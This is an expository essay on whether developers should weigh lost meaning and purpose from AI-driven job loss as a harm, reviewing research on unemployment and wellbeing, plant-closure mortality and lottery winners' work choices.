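# Loss of Meaning and Purpose from AI Automation as a Harm for Developers to Weigh

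## What work gives people besides pay, and what a harm assessment does

Automation transfers tasks from people to machines. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it from routine factory and clerical work to writing, diagnosis, design and programming. The usual worry is that people will lose their wages, but many people also get a reason to get up, some company, or the belief that they are useful from their jobs. If AI takes over work that people find purposeful, should its developers weigh that as a harm when deciding what to build and release, even if the people affected keep their incomes?

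The economist Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, describes two problems for a society without enough work for everyone. The economic problem is how to get an income to people whom the labour market no longer pays, and the meaning problem is how people find meaning once work is no longer central to their lives. Solving the economic problem could leave the meaning problem unsolved.

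Economists have written little about the meaning problem, partly because their textbook model excludes it. The model assumes that people dislike effort and work only for the wage, so anyone who stopped working on full pay would be better off. Few economists seem to believe this outside the model. Susskind quotes Daron Acemoglu, who studies automation at MIT, arguing that good jobs provide purpose and meaning and that redistribution does not. Susskind thinks this goes too far. He accepts that work can give some people meaning, but sees no evidence that people cannot find it elsewhere.

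The American public leans towards Acemoglu's view. In late 2025 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, reports that 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to welcome the freedom to follow their interests. Even among them, support was below 30%, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, where the results first appeared.

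Blue Rose has a political interest in the subject. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a Washington think tank on technology policy, attacks a later Blue Rose survey on AI because its last slide states its aim as finding rhetoric that wins support for Democrats. But a second pollster got similar answers. In Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), American adults chose between two statements in May 2026. 64% chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% chose the statement that it will free us to find more of both. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), another survey from the same group, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 65% agreed that people will lose purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. All of these answers are forecasts, mostly about other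 people. They show that the worry is common, but they are very little evidence of whether people with secure incomes and no job lose their purpose.

Survey answers about work and meaning depend a lot on the wording of the question. In the Elon survey, which asked about work directly, 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. Susskind cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies that asked adults to describe what gives their lives meaning, without mentioning work, and only 25% brought up their occupation.

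In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India about what they value in a job, with support from Google DeepMind. The main motive was the work itself for a third of workers, pay and benefits for 26%, the company and sense of community for 23%, and recognition for 17%. These proportions hardly varied with income or between office and manual workers. A majority said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Money therefore seems to be an adequate substitute for work to most workers, but a poor one to a sizeable minority. However, the offer was hypothetical and people were free to refuse it, while a worker whose employer replaces her with software has no such choice.

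### Meaning, purpose, life satisfaction and daily mood

Susskind says that scholars do not agree on what "meaning" means, and he is right that much of the argument about work and AI conflates different things. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) is a usable starting point. Subjective wellbeing covers how people experience and evaluate their own lives, and has three distinct parts: an evaluation of life, feelings, and a sense of living well that includes finding one's activities worthwhile. Chan and colleagues also look at mental, physical and cognitive health.

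Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. Daily mood is how the person feels from hour to hour or day to day. Purpose is the sense of having aims that direct one's life. Meaning is the broader sense that one's life or activity matters and makes sense. Many psychologists now treat purpose as one ingredient of meaning. Frank Martela and Michael Steger's scheme, which *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* builds on, has two others, significance (one's life seems worth living) and coherence (its events fit together). *ME-Work*, which presents a questionnaire about meaning in jobs, adds belonging, which some researchers reject as an ingredient.

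An invented case shows how mood, life satisfaction, purpose and meaning can change independently. Denise is 54 and translates patient leaflets for a hospital. AI takes over the translating, and the hospital agrees to pay her full salary until she draws her pension. Six months later her daily mood is better, because she sleeps until eight and no longer dreads the Thursday deadline. Her rating of her life has dropped from 8 to 6, because she feels discarded when she compares herself with friends who still work. She has lost her sense of purpose and can't name anything she is trying to get done by the spring. Her sense of meaning has barely changed. She still thinks that raising her sons and writing clear leaflets for twenty years mattered, and her life still makes sense to her. After another year she is running a campaign to keep the town swimming pool open. Her sense of purpose is back, but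 her mood is worse because she hates the council meetings, and her life satisfaction is still 6.

A developer who looked only at mood would record the first six months as a gain. Chan and colleagues report a similar gap among real unemployed people, whose mood often holds steady while their life satisfaction falls.

Some jobs are meaningful in themselves and some are not. In *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, Bankins and Formosa (2023) define meaningful work as the perception that one's work has worth, significance or a higher purpose. They also think the work should actually be worthwhile, so a contented worker could be mistaken about its worth. The anthropologist David Graeber described the reverse, where people in well-regarded law or finance jobs privately think their work is pointless. Someone who loses a job like that may lose little besides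 the pay.

### Jahoda's latent benefits and Fryer's reply

The best-known explanation of why Denise would feel worse even on full salary comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill had closed. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. As Susskind recounts, the villagers had more free time but borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and the men walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often.

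Jahoda later turned this into a theory. A job's manifest benefit is pay, which is why people take it. A job also has five latent, or unintended, benefits. It structures the day and the week, brings regular contact with people outside the family, ties the worker to goals larger than their own (which Jahoda called collective purpose), confers status and an identity, and keeps people active whether or not they feel like it. On this theory, unemployment hurts mainly because all five stop at once. Collective purpose is narrower than purpose as defined above, because it has to be shared. Denise's swimming pool campaign provides it, but teaching oneself the cello alone provides only purpose in the broader sense.

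David Fryer, a psychologist who criticised the theory in 1986, thought that most of the damage came from the loss of income. People without a wage cannot plan ahead, for example by signing a lease or committing to a course, because they do not know what they will be able to afford. Fryer held that this loss of control over their future distresses them far more than the loss of a daily routine. Marienthal cannot show whether he was right, because the villagers lost their wages and their jobs at the same time.

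The two theories predict different outcomes when someone replaces a worker's lost income. Jahoda's theory implies that much of the harm would remain, because a monthly payment doesn't provide colleagues, a timetable or standing, while Fryer's implies that most of it would disappear if the new income were secure. People can pay the rent with an allowance that a government could cut at the next budget, but they can't plan ten years ahead on it, so harm that persisted under such an allowance would not refute Fryer.

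Much of the policy debate depends on this disagreement, though often neither side states it. Susskind observes that people who think work and meaning are inseparable tend to favour a job guarantee, in which the state offers work to anyone without it, while those who expect people to find meaning elsewhere tend to favour a universal basic income. Both theories are probably partly right. *The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 sources and found that both the latent benefits and the money matter.

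### How researchers separate cause from correlation

If people without jobs are unhappier than people with jobs, the lack of work may not be the reason. Low mood and poor health can lead to job loss, so the jobless might have been unhappier anyway. Researchers could only rule this out directly by taking jobs away at random, which nobody would permit.

A natural experiment comes close to that, because an event outside people's control changes their situation for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. When a whole plant shuts, cheerful and depressed workers alike lose their jobs, so a researcher can compare them with similar workers at a plant that stayed open. Lottery draws let researchers study sudden wealth in the same way. These comparisons are still imperfect, since a closure can also depress the surrounding town, and lottery winners all bought tickets, so they may differ from people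 who don't play.

Sometimes the outside event only nudges people. A pension rule does not force anyone to retire, but it makes retiring at a certain age more attractive. Economists then use the rule as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the cause under study and has no other route to the outcome. Suppose a country raises its pension age from 62 to 64 for everyone born after a certain date, and a researcher surveys people aged 63 who were born just before or just after it. Among those who can already draw a pension, 60% have retired, and their average purpose score is 6.8 out of 10. Among those who cannot, 20% have retired and the average is 7.0. The rule moved only 40 people in every 100 into retirement, so those 40 must account for the whole gap of 0.2 points:

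effect of retiring = (6.8 − 7.0) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.5 points

The numbers are invented, but real studies use the same logic. Chan and colleagues describe one by Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis, which used differences between countries' retirement policies to estimate how early retirement affects cognitive ability.

The estimate applies only to people whose work status the rule changed, and it fails if the rule affects purpose in any way other than by changing whether people work. This could be a problem with pension ages, because reaching the official age also frees people from the social expectation that an able adult of working age should have a job. Someone may feel better after reaching that age even if their daily life stays the same.

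Studies also use different scales, so researchers often report results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A fall of 1 point on a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 is the same size as a fall of 4 points on a purpose questionnaire with a standard deviation of 8, because both are half a standard deviation. On a bell curve, a drop of that size takes a person from the middle of the group to a point where roughly 69% of the others score higher. The same average drop can occur because everyone falls by that amount or because a minority falls much further while the rest are unaffected, and researchers can't tell which from the average alone.

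### The steps of a harm assessment

A harm assessment is a developer's structured judgement of who a system could hurt, how badly, how likely that is and what would reduce the harm. Companies' frameworks differ in labels and detail, but the general steps are to identify, estimate, attribute, mitigate and decide. The system that replaced Denise can serve as an example.

To identify harms, the developer lists the groups the system could affect and how each could suffer. With a translation system, some translators will lose their jobs, others will stay on to correct machine drafts, and some students will never enter the trade. A harm that nobody lists won't be considered, and loss of meaning has been easy to leave off. Bankins and Formosa cite a review that distilled AI ethics guidelines into eleven principles, none of which mentioned meaningful work directly.

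Developers then estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. Severity depends on how far people's wellbeing falls, for how long, and how many people are affected. Estimating likelihood requires evidence beyond an occupation's exposure, which is the degree to which AI could do its tasks. A hospital might keep its translators, for example, and have them sit with patients instead.

The developer then has to work out how much of the harm to attribute to this product. If a rival would have launched an equally good system six months later, most of the translators would have lost their jobs anyway. The counterfactual share of the harm, the part that would not have happened without this release, might then be that they lost their jobs six months sooner.

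The best mitigation depends on whether Fryer or Jahoda is right. If Fryer is right, a fund that securely replaces the translators' salaries would remove most of the harm. If Jahoda is right, it would remove rather little, and the developer would do better to leave translators the parts of the job they value, or to pay for organised activities that give them company and a regular schedule.

Finally, the developer weighs the remaining harm against the benefits, which here include leaflets for patients who had none in their own language, and decides whether to release, change, delay or drop the system. Bankins and Formosa argue that organisations have strong moral reasons to support meaningful work, but that other considerations, such as efficiency, can outweigh them, and that some workers would happily trade meaning for more pay or leisure. On their view, a change that makes work less meaningful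 can be ethical, but whoever makes it has to count the loss. However, they write mainly about employers who bring AI into a workplace, and a developer is further removed from Denise than the hospital is.

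## What happens to people who lose their jobs against their will

In the Marienthal study, an early and unusually close look at involuntary job loss, Jahoda and her colleagues visited families in a village whose mill had closed. A minority still made plans and looked for work. The largest group had resigned themselves, keeping the house and the children in order but no longer expecting anything. The rest were in despair or had stopped looking after themselves and their homes, and these families had the least money. The team suspected that families declined from one state to the next as their savings ran out and their clothes wore through. They could not confirm this, because they had no record of how the same people had felt before the mill closed and no similar village with an open mill for comparison.

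### The first drop

The German Socio-Economic Panel has surveyed the same people every year since 1984. *Unemployment and happiness*, a research overview from IZA World of Labor, uses its data to follow 3,053 people who were unemployed in one year but had jobs in the four years on either side. Their life satisfaction began to fall before they lost their jobs, fell most in the year of unemployment, and rose again once they were back at work, though not quite to its original level.

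The effect of involuntary job loss varies widely around the average. Nearly half of the Germans who went from a job into unemployment reported no fall in life satisfaction, while about 5% reported a drop of five points or more on the 0 to 10 scale.

A meta-analysis, *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of the typical size of the gap in wellbeing. It pools 46 samples from 29 studies that followed people over time in rich countries. In the main analysis, which covers about 472,000 people, the unemployed scored 0.32 standard deviations below the employed on all kinds of wellbeing combined. If scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of employed people would score higher than the average unemployed person. The gap was 0.25 standard deviations for life satisfaction and 0.22 for mental health.

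Men fared worse than women, with a gap of 0.72 compared with 0.48 for women. Both figures exceed the overall 0.32 because they come from a smaller set of studies, so the difference between the sexes is more informative than either figure. Age and education made no clear difference, though few of the studies reported them.

Some of this gap exists because unhappy people are more likely to be out of work. Gedikli and colleagues tested for this by looking at two points in time. Unemployment at the first point predicted lower wellbeing at the second, after allowing for how people had felt at the start. Poor wellbeing at the first point also predicted unemployment at the second, and this link was the stronger of the two. Unemployment and poor wellbeing can reinforce each other, for instance if a depressed person interviews badly, stays unemployed and becomes more depressed.

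In *Unemployment and Health*, Picchio and Ubaldi (2022) gathered 327 results from 65 articles on outcomes ranging from life satisfaction and depression to hospital visits and smoking. They grouped the results by how well each study dealt with reverse causation, and the average correlation between unemployment and health was closer to zero in the groups with better methods. After correction for publication bias, it was −0.049 in studies that adjusted only for observable differences such as age or schooling, −0.020 in studies that mainly compared the same people over time, and −0.010 in studies that used an instrumental variable or compared changes in people who lost jobs with changes in similar people who didn't.

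These correlations make the differences between employed and unemployed people look smaller than they are, because unemployment is rare and a rare condition cannot correlate strongly with anything across a whole population. If 5% of a sample is unemployed and their wellbeing is 0.32 standard deviations lower, the correlation is only about −0.07. Picchio and Ubaldi also found that results for wellbeing and mental health were more negative than results for self-rated general health, by nearly 0.03 once they allowed for other differences between studies. Their near-zero estimate for the strictest methods therefore applies best to general health. Job loss probably does lower life satisfaction, but by less than the raw difference between people with and without jobs.

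### Longer unemployment

The Marienthal team thought the harm of unemployment grew with time, but modern evidence is split. Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.76 standard deviations for people unemployed for more than a year or two, over twice the overall figure, although it fell to 0.53 when they dropped the results hardest to convert to a common scale. Picchio and Ubaldi found that short and long spells of unemployment do similar damage. IZA World of Labor reaches the same conclusion, and adds that people do not seem to get used to being unemployed either.

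One likely reason for the disagreement is that cheerful, healthy people with useful contacts tend to find work first. Those still looking after two years would then have lower wellbeing than the newly unemployed, even if nobody's wellbeing had changed since the first month. The 0.76 figure reasonably describes how the long-term unemployed are doing, but it probably overstates the effect of the extra time without work.

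Long spells of unemployment may also make it harder to search effectively for work. IZA World of Labor describes research on "psychological scarcity", the sense of having less than one needs, which takes up attention that people need for other decisions. The least happy unemployed people search harder for work than other unemployed people but do not find it faster. They may also be the people employers least want to hire, so this evidence cannot prove that worrying about having too little makes their search less effective.

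### How much of the harm comes from losing the money

Researchers usually separate the effect of lost income from the other effects of unemployment by comparing people whose incomes changed by similar amounts. Suppose life satisfaction falls by 1 point among people who lose their jobs and a third of their household income, but by 0.2 points among people who lose a third of their income and keep their jobs. Lost income would then account for 0.2 points of the drop, and something else about having no job would account for the other 0.8. These numbers are invented, but real studies find the same pattern. According to IZA World of Labor, the drop stays very large after researchers control for income, and the non-financial effects of unemployment are larger than the effect of lost income.

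This supports Jahoda over Fryer, but less strongly than it seems to. Fryer argued that people without a wage cannot plan, and this year's income is a poor measure of that, because two people with the same income this year can have very different prospects for the next. In the 2012 German survey, 51.3% of the unemployed had "great worries" about their finances, against 17.3% of the employed. A calculation that holds only current income constant leaves the effect of fearing future poverty in the 0.8 points, where it can be mistaken for the effect of losing colleagues and routine.

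Measuring each benefit of work separately is more direct. *The Benefits of Work*, the meta-analysis of Jahoda's and Fryer's theories, did this with 1,147 effect sizes from 69,723 people. Employed people had more of all five latent benefits and less financial strain. Each of these was linked to lower distress and higher life satisfaction, and money was linked especially strongly to life satisfaction.

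The meta-analysis then estimated how much of the gap between people with and without jobs the benefits explain. They explained the entire gap in distress. Time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and money each contributed, and only enforced activity, the pressure to keep busy, did not. For life satisfaction, only collective purpose, status and financial strain contributed, and together they explained just part of the gap. Unemployment therefore also lowers life satisfaction through something that neither theory lists, possibly the social expectation that able adults should work.

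These are mostly correlations between survey answers, and people who are already distressed may well report less structure, fewer friends and more money trouble. Still, smaller studies give a similar ranking. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study by Peter Creed and Stewart Macintyre in which financial strain best predicted wellbeing among unemployed people, followed by some of the latent benefits, but not social contact. Across Europe, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and those who drop out of clubs and outings do so largely because they can't afford them.

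The evidence is mixed on whether more generous unemployment benefits reduce the harm, as they should if money matters this much. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), an older meta-analysis of 104 studies, found that the size of benefits made no difference to the gap in mental health between unemployed and employed people. Chan and colleagues cite comparisons between American states in which higher benefits reduced the effect of unemployment on suicide risk and self-reported health. The state comparisons are more convincing, because countries with different benefits also differ in many other ways. But benefits are temporary, so neither result shows what would happen to people with a guaranteed income for life.

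### Why life satisfaction can fall while daily mood holds steady

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction more reliably than it lowers daily mood. This is partly because people judge their lives by comparison, as Denise did with her friends who still had work, and partly because of how people spend the day.

Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed Germans to go through the previous day episode by episode and rate how they felt in each. The unemployed felt worse than the employed during the same activities, but they spent more of the day on activities people enjoy, because they did not have to work and most people don't much enjoy working. In a large British study that prompted people on their phones to rate their happiness, ratings were about 8 percentage points lower at work than during other activities.

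An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. An employed person spends eight hours at work with a mood of 5 out of 10 and eight hours on other things with a mood of 8:

average mood = (8 × 5 + 8 × 8) ÷ 16 = 6.5

An unemployed person spends four hours applying for jobs with a mood of 5. She has twelve hours for other things, but enjoys them less, with a mood of 7:

average mood = (4 × 5 + 12 × 7) ÷ 16 = 6.5

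Her average is the same, although she is less happy than the employed person whenever both are at leisure.

*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that disagree about how unemployment affects mood. Some found that unemployed people are sadder through the day, and others that they enjoy the day more. Surveys that ask people to recall their mood over several weeks tend to find a larger negative effect than studies that ask how people feel in the moment, perhaps because people's opinion of their lives affects how they remember their mood.

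Lawes and colleagues then ran their own study, one of very few to measure purpose directly. They recruited 1,540 Germans who still had jobs but had registered as jobseekers, as German law requires of people who expect to lose their work. Participants used an app to report their life satisfaction, their mood over the past week and their agreement with statements about purpose in life every month. On one day each month, the app also prompted them six times to report how they felt and whether what they were doing had a deeper meaning. The researchers mainly compared 95 people who became unemployed in a mass layoff or plant closure with 166 who had faced the same risk but stayed in work.

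Life satisfaction fell between the last month in the job and the first month without one. Mood and the measures of purpose and meaning did not change detectably, and wellbeing was generally stable over the following months. Among people who had registered for other reasons, life satisfaction fell less, and the fall could have been due to chance. This difference fits poorly with Picchio and Ubaldi, who found milder effects in studies of plant closures.

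This result is evidence against the fear that people lose their purpose along with their jobs, but it has clear limits. The main group had only 95 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Just over 1% of those invited took part. Everyone already expected to lose their job when the study began, so a loss of purpose that came with the announcement would not show up as a change in the month they left. The study also provides little evidence about people who have been unemployed for years.

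Research on unemployment has much more evidence on distress and life satisfaction than on purpose. None of the studies in the meta-analysis by Gedikli and colleagues measured purpose or meaning as an outcome. *The Benefits of Work* treats collective purpose as something a job supplies, and tests whether people who lack it are more distressed. Some indirect evidence points against the German result. Lawes and colleagues cite diary studies in which people found work more meaningful than many other activities, even when they did not enjoy it. If so, a day without work could feel just as pleasant but contain less that seems worth doing.

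### Deaths and depression after plant closures

Official records of deaths and hospital stays cover far more people than surveys do, and they do not depend on how people answer questions. *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011) used these records to follow 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. All had worked full time and had been steadily employed for years. The study compared them with men of similar health, education and work history at firms that were not shrinking.

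In the year of the closure, the men who lost their jobs were 84% more likely to die than the others. Their risk was 36% higher from the first to the fourth year afterwards, and 10% higher over the first twenty years. Chan and colleagues give slightly different figures for the version published in 2012, with 79% in the year of displacement and 11% after twenty years. The twenty-year figure in the 2011 paper counts all deaths over the period, so it doesn't show how much higher the men's risk was in the twentieth year itself. The closures did more than bring forward deaths that would soon have happened anyway, because the two groups' totals had still not evened out after twenty years.

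The extra deaths came from heart and circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol and mental illness. Cancer deaths did not rise, which suggests that the displaced men were not simply less healthy to begin with. If they had been, more of them would probably have died of cancer too, whereas losing a job should have little effect on cancer in the short run.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the work records of Pennsylvanians from the 1970s and 1980s to death records. Men with long service were 50 to 100% more likely to die in the year after losing their jobs than otherwise expected. Twenty years later, their annual risk of death was still 10 to 15% higher. If that increase continued indefinitely, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier.

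Percentages like these sound alarming partly because few men of working age die in any given year. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020), which links the records of couples, reports the harm in absolute numbers. For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 27 additional deaths within five years and 115 within twenty. About 40% of these were deaths of the men's partners, which a study of displaced workers alone would miss.

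Browning and Heinesen discuss Swedish research by Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie, who also found excess deaths among men in the first four years after a plant closed, but no excess after that. In the same Swedish data, job loss had no effect on men's hospital admissions for mental illness, whereas in Denmark it had a large one. The rise in men's deaths therefore looks well established for the first few years, but less so for the decades after.

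All these studies count everyone whose workplace closed, including people who started a new job the following week, so the effect on those who stayed out of work could be much larger. The studies also can't establish why people died, because death records don't distinguish between the effects of lost income, heavier drinking and the loss of a reason to get up.

The safety net seems to matter for depression. Chan and colleagues report a study of the recession after 2008 in which plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, though both increases could still be small. Savings protected the Americans but not the Europeans, as one would expect if Europeans could rely on the state instead. This fits Fryer's theory fairly well, although the two continents also differ in their attitudes to work. But Denmark has one of the more generous welfare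 systems, and men there still died in greater numbers after their plants closed.

### Whether the damage outlasts unemployment

Most people who lose a job find another, but their wellbeing can stay lower than before, which researchers call scarring. The German records still show a small shortfall in wellbeing after four years back at work. IZA World of Labor suggests this may be because people feel less secure than before or had to accept worse jobs.

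The sociologist Tamkinat Rauf challenged the idea in 2021, when she applied newer methods to American data and found that people did recover. Andreas Eberl and colleagues then applied the same methods to a long-running German survey and found that the harm lasted at least five years after people returned to work. Chan and colleagues, who describe both studies, add that scarring may be particularly severe for people who were unemployed when young.

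Whether people recover from losing a job depends a good deal on what counts as recovery. Life satisfaction often starts to fall before the job ends, when everyone knows the firm is in trouble. Suppose someone rates his life at 7.5 three years before a layoff, 7 in the year before, 6 while unemployed and 7 in his next job. He has recovered completely compared with the year before the layoff, but he is still half a point below where he was three years before it. Researchers also need to know how satisfied he would have been without the layoff, because life satisfaction changes with age.

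The two recent studies used the same methods, so their different results could reflect a real difference between the countries. Workers in the US change jobs more often, and American employers may read less into a layoff. Neither study tested that explanation. Both sides agree that getting a new job helps a great deal, but they disagree about the last part of the recovery.

### What would differ under AI

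A machinist whose plant closed in Denmark in 1990 could apply to other plants, but a translator whose hospital has switched to AI will find that other hospitals are switching too. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could eliminate whole categories of jobs, which would make people with specialised skills much less likely to return to similar work. They expect this to lead to longer unemployment and more psychological harm.

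The first half of that is plausible wherever AI takes over most of an occupation. The second half is less certain, because it isn't clear that long unemployment does more harm per year than short unemployment. Even if it doesn't, people who stay unhappy for longer would still suffer more in total. The main risk is that displaced workers would not recover as most unemployed people have so far.

Their expectations could also make unemployment worse. A follow-up to the German app study, *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2025), found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction especially among people who doubted that they would find another job. Earlier research had found that unemployed people with good prospects were more satisfied with their lives than employed people who thought they were about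 to be laid off. A translator who believes that her profession is finished is in a worse position than one who has only lost a contract, even if both are out of work for the same length of time.

Mass displacement might hurt each person less in one respect. Unemployed people tend to feel better when many others around them are also out of work, probably because there is less shame in it. Their health does not seem to benefit in the same way. Browning and Heinesen found that plant closures caused more deaths where local unemployment was high. This may be because it is harder to find another job in those places.

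The harm would also reach people who keep their jobs. In Germany, a rise of one percentage point in the unemployment rate is associated with a fall of 0.04 points in employed workers' life satisfaction, largely because they feel less secure. Unemployed Germans rate their lives about 1.3 points lower than employed ones, so if one more worker in 100 loses a job, that person's life satisfaction might fall by 1.3 points. If 93 others are still working and each loses 0.04 points, their combined loss is about 3.7 points. Recessions harm people in other ways too, so not all of that loss comes from fear of losing a job. But a developer who counted only the people whose jobs disappeared could miss a large part of the harm.

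## Whether money can replace work: lottery winners and cash experiments

Lottery winners can help show how far money alone would repair the harm of unemployment, because a large prize removes the need to work but doesn't take away the job. A few experiments test this more directly by giving some people money and others a job that pays the same amount.

### The study of 22 winners

The popular belief that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else comes in large part from a 1978 study. Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas, found through phone books. The winners had received an average of $1.18 million, in 2011 dollars. The two groups did not differ significantly in how happy they were, had been or expected to be.

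With so few people, the 1978 study could easily have missed a real difference. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) converts its result into an effect per $100,000 won. Scaled to the average prize, the paper's figures imply that the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than their neighbours, with a 95% range from 0.41 less happy to 0.74 happier. The winners could therefore have been somewhat less happy than their neighbours or much happier.

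The comparison group was a problem too, since the people from the phone book were not lottery players and may have differed from the winners to begin with. The researchers also relied only on the winners' memories of how happy they had been before the draw.

### The Swedish lottery study

Lindqvist and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing Swedes who had the same chance of winning. In a subscription lottery, they matched each large winner with four non-winners of the same sex and year of birth who held the same number of tickets that month. They also studied a scratch card that gave some buyers a place on a television show, where a second draw decided the size of their prize. Among these winners, they compared people who had won the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules, so that only chance decided who got more.

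In 2016 Sweden's statistics agency mailed a questionnaire to these players, 5 to 22 years after their draw. The cover letter did not mention lotteries, so that people would not answer as "lottery winners". The agency received 3,362 responses (a 69% response rate) from players who had won a total of $277 million. The researchers had published their analysis plan before they saw any answers, which kept them from picking the most striking results afterwards.

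| Outcome | Scale | Effect of $100,000 in standard deviations | Effect in points on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 1 to 6 | 0.067 | 0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0 to 10 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| Happiness | 0 to 10 | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Mental health | 12 to 48 | 0.013 | 0.07 |

Money clearly improved life satisfaction and satisfaction with finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could be zero. The mental health questions covered how often people had experienced various good and bad feelings in the past two weeks, so they come closest to measuring daily mood. The happiness question ("All things considered...") falls somewhere between mood and an evaluation of life.

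The increase of 0.07 points seems tiny partly because $100,000 spread over 20 years provides only about $6,000 a year, and the median household in the study already had $47,000 a year after tax. The effect on life satisfaction was about as large as the ordinary difference between richer and poorer Swedes would predict, but the effects on happiness and mental health were only about a third as large as predicted. Richer people tend to be happier and have better mental health, but much of the reason seems to be something other than their money.

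The money's effect on winners' life satisfaction did not fade with time, contrary to popular belief. Among those who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than for the whole group. Earlier research on the same lotteries found that winners typically spent their prizes slowly and put a good part of them into savings and investments, often low-risk ones.

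Most of the rise in life satisfaction seems to come from feeling better about money. When Lindqvist and colleagues held financial satisfaction constant, the effect of prizes on life satisfaction shrank by 73%. This doesn't prove that financial satisfaction came first, since people who are satisfied with their lives may also judge their finances more favourably. But prizes had no clear effect on satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home or neighbourhood, and only a marginal effect on satisfaction with spare time.

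These results allow a very rough estimate of what it would cost to make up for unemployment. The meta-analysis by Gedikli and colleagues put the gap in life satisfaction between people with and without jobs at 0.25 standard deviations. At 0.037 per $100,000, a person would need about $680,000 to close it:

0.25 ÷ 0.037 × $100,000 ≈ $680,000

The true figure could be much higher, because the second $100,000 probably does less good than the first, and only 95 of the prizes in the survey exceeded $600,000. Lindqvist and colleagues also warn that losing money may hurt more than winning it helps. Even if money restored a person's life satisfaction, she might still have nothing she wanted to do.

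The lottery research has no evidence on purpose or meaning. Lindqvist and colleagues compare their Swedish study with five earlier ones, and all six measured happiness, mental health or life satisfaction instead. Their questionnaire did ask how satisfied people were with their work, but the respondents' average age was about 60, and half of them left the question blank, probably because they had retired.

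The earlier studies add little evidence on the other outcomes either, because most of their prizes were small. In a British study, for example, 137 winners received $8,800 on average. If the effect it found on mental health grew in proportion to the prize, $100,000 would improve a person's mental health by almost three standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

### What winners do about work

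Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89% of lottery winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies, where the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million in 2026 dollars.

Some lottery winners keep their jobs but work less. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, surveyed Swedish winners in 2005 and found that fewer than 12% had quit. About 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave, 16% had cut their hours, and 62% had done none of these. (Some had made more than one change, so the figures total more than 100%.) According to Chan and colleagues, many of those who took leave did so for a few weeks at a time. These winners wanted more control over their time, but most did not want to give up their jobs to get it.

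The American evidence is weaker. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, wrote to 1,337 winners in Ohio and Iowa. The winners they analysed had won an average of $3.63 million in 1999 dollars. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* reports that 63% stayed in full-time work at the same company, 11% went part-time with the same employer, and 6% stopped working for a while and then went back. But only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire returned it, and people who had moved away and changed their lives completely may have been especially hard to reach.

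Arvey and colleagues also cite a 1978 study by the sociologist Roy Kaplan that is hard to reconcile with the 85 to 89% range. Nearly 80% of the people in it who won $1 million left their jobs, compared with about 25% of those who won $50,000. A million dollars bought much more in the 1970s, which may partly explain why so many left. The finding that most winners keep working is common but not universal.

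Earnings records are more reliable than questionnaires that most recipients don't return. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?* summarises a Swedish study of 249,278 people in which both winners and their spouses worked less after a win. Lindqvist and colleagues, who also carried out that study, describe the reductions as modest and spread fairly evenly over the years. Chan and colleagues estimate that winners spend about 11% of their unearned income on extra free time over a lifetime, which means that someone who wins $100,000 gives up roughly $11,000 in earnings.

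### Why winners stay

Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that work has value beyond pay. That may well be true, but there are also more ordinary reasons to stay in a job.

Many prizes are too small to retire on. At the rate Lindqvist and colleagues use, the average Swedish prize of just under $400,000 would provide about $24,000 a year for 20 years, which is not enough for most people in their forties to live on for the rest of their lives. The size of the prize substantially affected whether Swedish winners took leave or cut their hours. In the American study, too, winners of larger prizes were more likely to stop working.

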